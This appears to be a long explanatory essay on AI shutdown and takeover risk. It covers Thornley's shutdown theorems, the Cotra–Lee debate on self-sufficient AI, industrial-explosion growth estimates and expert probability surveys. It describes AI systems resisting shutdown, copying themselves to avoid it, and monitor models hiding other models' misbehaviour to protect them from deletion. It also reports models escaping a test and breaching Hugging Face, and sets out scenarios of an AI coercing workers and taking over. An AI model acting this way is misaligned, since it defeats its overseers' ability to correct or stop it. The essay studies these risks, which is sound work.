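### Must a useful machine resist?

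In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks what happens if engineers fail to give a machine the right aim and have to rely on a shutdown button. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions of rationality. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

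The further ahead a robot plans, the more reason it may have to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose a robot does one unit of useful work a day, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off tomorrow. It could remove that risk by giving up five days' work, starting today. If the robot looks only three days ahead, this isn't worthwhile, because it would give up three units to save an average of one and a half. If it looks 100 days ahead, it would give up five units to save about 50. Employers want machines that plan ahead, so they would be paying for an ability that also makes the machines harder to switch off.

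Thorstad answers that the theorems leave out what happens when somebody asks the machine to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found than leave it, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once people ask. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. For Thornley's theorems to imply a catastrophe, the machine would have to be badly confused about human wishes or almost indifferent to them. Thorstad grants that his dog often disobeys him, but he is confident that it isn't a danger to him.

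The reply is fair within limits, but the dog is reassuring partly because people bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with humans, and partly because a dog can't do much damage. The tests show that today's language models usually do follow clear requests. Højmark and colleagues found it hard to establish whether later models will follow them for the right reason.

Thornley and others have tried to get around the problem by training agents to be indifferent to how long they run. In a small simulated world, such an agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but it is as likely to choose a short run as a long one, so it has no motive to seek more time. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent worse at its job. If five more steps would earn it a thousand more coins, it still chooses the longer run only half the time. He calls the lost performance a safety tax, and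 thinks developers need better evidence of the danger before they accept that loss. The loss would be easier to justify for a machine that controls weapons than for one that tidies a warehouse.

### Getting to the switch in time

Being able to shut a machine down only helps if someone realises that they should. Anyone in the room can see a robot dog misbehaving, but software failures are harder to spot and can be over quickly. The stock market's Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes. Companies increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because people can't read everything they produce, but this may not be reliable either. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which models protected other models from deletion. A monitor that hid another system's misbehaviour to protect it would be useless, whatever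 the cause. One suggested explanation for the Berkeley result is that training models not to cause harm may have taught them to treat deleting a working AI as a harm.

Software can also run in more than one place, and Thornley mentions copying itself to new servers as one way an AI system could avoid shutdown. AI systems have already gotten out of the computers where their makers put them. OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

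People would have to be almost perfect at finding copies. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, and each search is independent of the others. They would find all of ten copies about 90% of the time, all of a hundred about 37% of the time, and all of a thousand about once in 23,000 attempts. But a surviving copy isn't necessarily dangerous. A copy stored on a disk could do nothing until someone or something ran it, and, as Karnofsky admits, most of the servers are in a few places that people could attack. Shutting those down would leave any remaining copies with far fewer servers to run on, if the authorities were willing to accept the consequences.

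Robots are easier to stop than programs. Walking robots need frequent recharging, so people could often wait behind a locked door until the battery ran out. Cutting the power can make such robots fall, but engineers can design a safe way for them to stop. A physical switch that the robot's software cannot override would have stopped Palisade's robot dog, and it would protect people equally well against a hacker or a bad update. The switch would not help much if the robots were far away, armed, or too numerous for people to reach.

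The hardest case is a machine that people can switch off but depend on. Suppose a city's hospitals use one AI system to schedule operations and check drug doses. Engineers find signs of a fault and think there is a 2% chance that it will kill 100 people that day, or two expected deaths. If turning the system off for the day would cause five deaths, they should leave it on. If the hospitals had kept enough trained staff to take over, so that turning it off would cause only one death, they should turn it off. The fault is the same in both cases and the machine doesn't resist being switched off, so the right decision depends on whether people prepared to manage without it.

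Such preparation is expensive because it means paying for staff who are rarely needed and equipment that stands idle, while competitors save the money. The CrowdStrike failure gave some idea of the damage an abrupt stop can do. Officials who remembered it might hesitate to order a much larger shutdown because of a suspicion, and they would usually be right to hesitate, because most suspicions would be false alarms. Hospitals already test their backup generators by briefly switching over to them. They could test their independence from an AI system in the same way, by turning it off on an ordinary day and seeing what stopped working.

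## Could machines keep going without people?

AI systems depend on people to fuel power stations, mine ore, make chips and mend cables. Machines that killed all these people would soon lose their electricity and have no way to get new parts. This dependence would protect people even after a takeover, but only for as long as it lasted.

### From quartz to new robots

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At that point, people would lose the protection that comes from AI depending on them.

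A population of AI systems and robots without people would have to keep its existing equipment working, using robots to repair power lines, cooling systems and buildings. It would also have to grow. At first the AI systems could run more copies of themselves on the same computers by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more chips. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build data centers and power plants for the finished chips. They would also have to make more robots, which takes steel, copper, motors, gears and batteries.

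To keep going without people, machines would need a complete supply chain from rock to chip. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* maps the physical supplies behind AI, with 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Every machine of the type that prints the finest circuits is built in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. These machines use light produced by a laser that vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Even Brazilian sugar cane is part of the chain, as a source of material for a film inside Nvidia's chips. Machines would not need all 109 stages, because the map also includes a parallel Chinese chain and the companies that sell AI services.

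Machines would need more than intelligence to keep going without people. An AI system might know how to run a power grid, but if people still did the physical work and there were too few robots to replace them, the grid would probably go dark when those people died. Cotra expects no more than a couple of years between AI knowing how to do such work and actually doing it, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate.

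### How many people do the machines need?

Machines can do most of the work in an industry and still produce nothing without people. Cotra gives the example of farming in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost all their machines, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared, because the tractors would sit idle. She argues that the same has always been true of every major part of the economy. She calls the point at which machines can first produce anything without people "adequacy", and self-sufficient AI would need to reach it at every step of the supply chain.

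Chip factories are closer than farms to running without people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has 2,000 to 5,000 machines in each plant and uses AI to manage them. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be on site, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. But those engineers keep the machines working, so the jobs that still had to be done on site were probably the hardest to automate.

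Robot factories need people too. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. The headline of *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) includes the phrase "Robots Build Robots", but for now the robots only assist with manufacturing, testing and storage.

Nobody has counted how many people AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people.

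An AI could not secretly bribe or threaten tens of millions of workers, many of whom would rebel if they saw it killing everyone else. If it needed only a few thousand, it could perhaps recruit or coerce them, and then survive a catastrophe that killed almost everybody. Cotra therefore thinks governments should watch the number of workers an AI needs long before that number reaches zero.

She suggests that the remaining workers might not need skills, since they could wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks such a society might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people put up with it, but that it would take far more than thousands of workers because the work is so scattered. If the machines need ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect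 cables.

This is a good objection if the AI has to keep a modern economy going. It is weaker if the AI only has to keep a few data centres running while it builds more robots, because it could do without most of those mines and telephone poles for years.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that the physical world can catch up so fast.

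His doubts come partly from experience. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, although he knows of no breakthrough they still needed. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits held them back.

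Lee thinks robot bodies, especially the hands, are far from good enough, while Cotra thinks poor control is the larger problem. The tests of autumn 2026 favour Cotra's view, since better software quickly raised success rates. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, adds that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

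**Reliability and repair.** A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Whether a robot fleet could sustain itself depends on how much work each repair takes. Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns, and fixing it takes 20 hours of other robots' work, including making the parts. The fleet then spends a fifth of its working time on repairs, which is tolerable. If fixing it takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing but repair each other, and if it takes more, the fleet shrinks. This seems to be Lee's strongest point about robot bodies, because better software could help design a better motor but cannot stop it from wearing out.

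**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge beforehand because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be able to work out the rest by trial and error.

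Cotra's first answer is better. If AI systems began learning to make chips only after people had died, their existing chips would be wearing out as they learned. The first answer depends on whether chipmakers would gain much from replacing their experts, and Lee isn't sure that they would. But demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and a shortage of trained workers is one of the obstacles to building chip factories in America, so chipmakers have a reason to try replacing their experts.

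Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot that is bolted to the floor. That may be cheaper than building a humanoid that can do everything. But if the people died, the small gaps would compound. Suppose a chain has 109 stages, as Globaia's map does, and each has a 99% chance of running without people. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 109 run is about one in three. At 95% each, it is less than one in 200.

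Cotra replies that the chances would not be independent. She expects general-purpose robots to take over the leftover tasks, much as general language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. A robot that could fill the gap at one stage could probably fill it at many others. So the argument depends heavily on whether companies buy general-purpose robots or keep hiring people to fill the gaps. Lee's prediction is plausible as long as human labor is cheap.

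AI systems might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it might take decades. There is little evidence either way. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have studied how capable AI may become much more than how hard such technologies would be to build. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply that quickly. But flies cannot build a power station, and Epoch AI calls the comparison weak evidence about machines.

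### Robots that build robots

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots in use. That could be too slow if robots built the robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe this possibility in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages, which may overlap:

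1. AI-directed human labour. AI systems tell workers what to do and reorganise factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work. Together, these changes would multiply physical output by about ten.
2. Fully autonomous robot factories. Robots replace the human workers. No single robot would copy itself, but all the factories together could make every part of every machine they contained.
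3. Nanotechnology. Very small machines build things, and their numbers might double in days or weeks.

AI becomes self-sufficient in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly the robots could then double in number, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control them.

American manufacturers produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment they own, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to reproduce themselves. Running the factories day and night under better management could shorten this to a year or less.

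Their other estimate starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it could earn back its $100,000 cost in five months. Building the new factories would lengthen this to one or two years, and replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI would shorten that to about one year.

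Davidson and Hadshar call this work rough, and the doubling time they suggest changes from around a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, later did much more detailed work.

Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used in aluminium smelting. Binder adds the machinery and buildings that each industry needs and how fast they wear out, and replaces the workers with robots and computers. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything they make.

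Suppose a much simpler economy contains only machines, and each $1 million worth of them produces $600,000 worth of new machines per year, not counting replacements for those that wear out. If all the new machines start working immediately, the economy grows continuously at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. If people take half of this net output, the rate falls to 30% and doubling takes about 28 months.

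Binder's post *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a doubling time for the real American economy of nine months to 1.2 years with full reinvestment, or 1.2 to 2.2 years with a plausible amount of consumption.

Binder's figure is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both start from how much American equipment produces in a year, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for drawing their attention to that approach. The agreement mainly shows that their rough calculation gives about the same result as a more careful one.

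The yearly doubling would take time to start, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this shift and finds that energy production would take about four years to double, then about two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* describes ways to speed up growth with existing technology. Robots don't need offices, and building a machine to last 30 years wastes money if the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again, because a 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per ton than a modern one. Binder's central estimate is that, with such changes, the economy could double every four to eight months.

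### What could slow it down?

The usual objection is that some things take a long time to build, however many robots there are. SemiWiki reports that TSMC chairman C. C. Wei says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) describes the fastest expansion in the company's history, with five factories for its newest chips starting up in one year. If Wei is right, TSMC must have begun building most of them years earlier.

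Delays slow growth but don't necessarily stop it. Suppose an economy would grow at 80% a year if new machines and buildings went to work immediately. If they take *T* years to start working, those starting today date from when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = 0.8 × *e*^(−*gT*).

| Delay before new equipment works | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10 months |
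| 1 year | 49% | 17 months |
| 4 years | 27% | 31 months |

Even if every machine in the economy took as long to build as a chip factory, output would double in about two and a half years. But companies would have to plan far ahead. If demand for chips doubled every year and a factory took four years to build, they would have to start building capacity today for 16 times the current demand.

Mines raise the same problem. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader says that a new mine typically takes over a decade to get from exploration to feasibility, then more than four years to plan and build. Davidson replies that if construction takes three years, robots could still double every year as long as each round of building produced eight times as many mines as the last. That would require the robots to find enough good deposits in time. Binder thinks the cost would be bearable,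 because mining is only about 1% of output.

Energy may set a firmer limit. Another reader notes that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make. A factory running on today's panels therefore could not double much faster than that. Binder also finds that growth without fossil fuels would be slower, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

Consumption could slow growth more than any of these. Davidson says that people consume about 80% of output today and reinvest 20%, and that if this continued, doubling would take five times as long as in the original estimate. Binder expects competition between countries to push investment up. Human consumption would not slow the growth of machines that had outlived humanity, because no people would be left to consume the output.

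People could also remain necessary for some tasks. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems because, if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a reasonable answer to an economist who doubts that output could grow so fast, but it does not answer Lee, because an economy that needs people for one task in 20 would still stop if they all died. A country could therefore go through most of an industrial explosion before its machines became self-sufficient.

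The largest gap in Binder's analysis is that it assumes AI can already do all human work. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the EA Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder's doubling times apply only once robots can do the work, and Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when that will be.

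### How long would 100 million robots a year take?

HumanoidMegaHub's shipment figures up to September suggest a total of about 50,000 humanoids for 2026. Making 100 million a year, slightly more than the world's annual output of motor vehicles, would require a 2,000-fold increase, or about eleven doublings.

| Output doubles every | Where the pace comes from | Time for 11 doublings |
|---|---|---|
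| 6 months | Humanoid production, 2022–2025 | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | Estimates for robots that build robots | 11 years |
| 2 years | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 22 years |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of all the world's robots | 66 years |

The slowest and fastest paces are both poor guides. The six-year figure covers all kinds of robots, including mature types such as factory arms, and comes from a time when no robot could replace human workers in general. The six-month figure starts from a tiny number of humanoids, which companies bought mostly for research and publicity.

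If production gets cheaper with experience, growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate might double after every one to five doublings. If it did so after every three, starting from one doubling a year, all 11 doublings would take about five and a half years.

Human workers could handle the early doublings of robot production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many humanoids ordinary companies with human workers could make if the robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They think an output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Reaching five million would take between six and seven doublings from the 2026 level in four years. There are precedents for growth like this, such as American fighter plane production in the Second World War,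 which went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year.

Manufacturers would probably run short first of reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if humanoids took the entire world supply of the scarcest types, manufacturers could make only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière expect that limit to rise, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Building new factories would add a delay of six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

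Self-sufficient AI might not need 100 million robots a year. Cotra speaks of millions of robot bodies in total. If manufacturers doubled their output of humanoid robots every year from 50,000, they would have made over 12 million within seven years, though some may have worn out by then.

This arithmetic makes Lee's figure of less than 10% within twenty years look too low. If good general-purpose robots arrived in eight years and output then doubled yearly, there would be time for 11 doublings, even if production had not grown before then. Cotra's ten-year forecast leaves much less time. Capable robots would have to arrive within a few years, be durable enough to be worth repairing, and spread through mines and power stations as well as factories. A long delay in any of these would make her forecast wrong.

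### Signs to watch for

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoids companies make and what the robots can do. Lee pays particular attention to cost and repair, and Cotra to how much of the supply chain behind AI still needs human manual labor.

| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Type of robot | Companies use humanoids for a growing share of all jobs | Companies buy specialised robots and hire people to assist them |
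| Breakdowns | Robots run for months and repair each other | Robots need frequent repairs by people |
| Skill | Steady gains in hands and on unfamiliar tasks | Progress stalls |
| Chip factories, mines and power stations | Fewer people on site each year, including for repairs | The same repair and odd jobs remain |
| People needed to sustain AI | Falls towards thousands | Stays in the millions |

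Some evidence from 2026 favours Cotra. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Companies shipped more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. But few of these robots do factory or warehouse work, so the rise doesn't yet show that humanoids are replacing workers. Today's humanoids also tend to overheat, which favours Lee.

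The number of people AI depends on would be the most direct sign of whether machines could keep going without us, but it is also the hardest to measure. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. Companies would have little reason to test this by sending all their workers home. Governments could still ask the operators of chip factories and power stations how long each site has run with nobody inside, and what made someone go in.

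## How likely do experts think a machine catastrophe is?

Estimating the probability of a machine catastrophe requires combining the probabilities of several conditions, only one of which is that machines could keep going without people. People who have tried put the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its power anywhere from about one in five million to 99.99%.

### Multiplying the steps

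Suppose a takeover requires five conditions. The chance that all five hold is the product of their separate chances.

| Chance of each condition | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who gives each condition even odds and someone who finds each one fairly likely reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of ten, though their views on each condition may seem close.

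The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance of that condition *given that all the earlier ones hold*. For example, people are more likely to lose the ability to switch off a machine if it is already cleverer than its operators and has a reason to stay on. This higher figure belongs in the calculation, even though a person may think losing that ability is very unlikely in general.

Splitting conditions into more steps can make the total probability too low. If someone splits each of five 80% conditions into two steps, the total should stay at 33%, so each step needs to be about 89%. But people who are used to saying 80% tend to keep saying it, and ten steps at 80% give only 11%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that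 at least one does is 14%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would allow them to do. Carlsmith estimates the chance of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

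| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
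| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects, whether or not anyone survives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps. He calls his numbers "subjective, unstable", and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

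The total can rise considerably even if a person's view of how dangerous the machines are stays the same. Anyone who now regards the first two steps as certain gets about 10% from the other four. The total also depends heavily on the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%. With his other estimates unchanged, raising both to 60% gives 12%, and lowering both to 20% gives just over 1%. Nobody has data to show which is closer to the truth.

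The probability people give a step also depends on how it is worded. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's third step with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones. This is much easier to accept, because a single badly trained system would make it true. But anyone who gives this step a higher probability should give the later steps lower ones, since one rogue system is less likely than many to defeat everybody.

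Reviewers who put their own probabilities into Carlsmith's steps disagreed even more. Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, while that of Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, was more than 77%. Breaking the question into steps showed where the two disagreed but did not bring their estimates closer.

### What would have to save us?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive AI. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If people survive, at least one premise must be false. They identify four main ways that could happen, each with its own difficulty.

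- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody can build an AI powerful enough. But a great deal of talent and money is going into the attempt, and a machine might not need to be superhuman to be dangerous.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But every country would have to agree, and each would gain by carrying on.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. But they might still compete with people for resources, or object to being controlled.
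- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them. But even a small failure rate adds up over a long time.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so multiplying their chances of failure gives the chance of destruction. Cappelen and his co-authors calculate this for several imaginary people.

| Outlook | Chance that each story saves us, if those before it fail | Chance of destruction |
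|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% for each | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% for each | 6% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% for each | 66% |

They think the strong optimist is overconfident and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become powerful enough has to be 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the risk that low. But they consider the next few thousand years, and count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction. Their 5% therefore covers far more than Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

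Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns that such "linear" models of risk have limits. One is that the same cause may defeat several protections. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fierce race between countries, and each of the four protections fails 80% of the time if there is a race and 20% of the time if there isn't. The chance that all four fail is about 21%, but multiplying their overall failure rates of 50% gives only 6%. Cappelen and his co-authors allow for this by making each figure conditional on the earlier failures, but few people could make that adjustment in their heads.

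Soares has objected to this picture because he thinks survival requires many things to go right. If four independent things each have a 50% chance, the risk is 6% if any one of them would save us and 94% if we need all four. Both pictures could be partly right, because a single protection may have many requirements. Alignment would save us on its own, for example, but engineers would have to discover a method and every company with a powerful system would have to use it properly.

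Another approach looks at how often comparable things have happened, instead of breaking the risk into steps. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applies this to superhuman AI and gets estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070. Comparisons with asteroids and supernovae suggest a tiny risk, while the arrival of a cleverer species suggests a much larger one, because many large animals died out soon after people reached them. The same comparisons suggest that AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of the resources people now hold, so they support a fear of losing power more than a fear of extinction. Freitas-Groff concludes that the worry is not a case of Pascal's mugging, though most of the comparisons do not make extinction more likely than not.

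### What AI researchers say

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked different groups different versions of the question about human extinction.

| What AI might cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
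| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

The researchers were also more divided than the averages show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that, of the 1,321 who answered the general question, the middle 90% gave figures from 0% to 70%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to three times the median.

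Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they did not expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, those dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such effects as a well-known weakness of expert surveys. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

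Most of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the results are too high. But researchers who are optimistic about AI's progress may have been keener to answer, and it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the figures. Grace, who has led the survey four times, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods.

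The answer depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard, asked a nearly identical question, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, three times that of the researchers. People who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried than most, but the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced since the researchers were surveyed.

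Newer surveys often ask what experts want done. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. Neither result gives a probability, since someone who thinks the risk is 1% may want to stop, while someone who thinks it is 10% may want to continue because of the benefits.

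Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Most answers gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models' answers vary far less than people's do, but Kauk doubts that they are independent, since the models were trained on texts that include the published polls. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may therefore wrongly conclude that experts agree.

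### What forecasters say

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute also consults superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political and economic events. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median AI expert gave 12%. The two groups argued for months, with a financial incentive to persuade each other, but the gap barely narrowed.

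The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two futures.

| Chance that AI kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one.

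The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, while members of the public gave only 35%.

Estimates can depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, far above the panel's 1% by 2030. But in that study a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone.

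None of these headline figures is specifically about robots. The panel most often chose AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as possible causes of the smaller disaster, followed by military systems. Kauk's list of causes mentions autonomous weapons only as one example of a dangerous race. The experts are mostly estimating what software might do, and the question behind the "10%" was not about an army of humanoids.

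The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters' and experts' 2022 predictions with events up to mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well on 38 short-term questions, so their record gives no reason to prefer the 2% to the 12%. Both had underestimated how fast AI would improve on three standard tests, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If they still underestimate it, the rapid row of the table deserves more attention than they would give it.

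Individual researchers often go much higher. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists others, from Yann LeCun, who thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%, but says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

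### The sceptics' case

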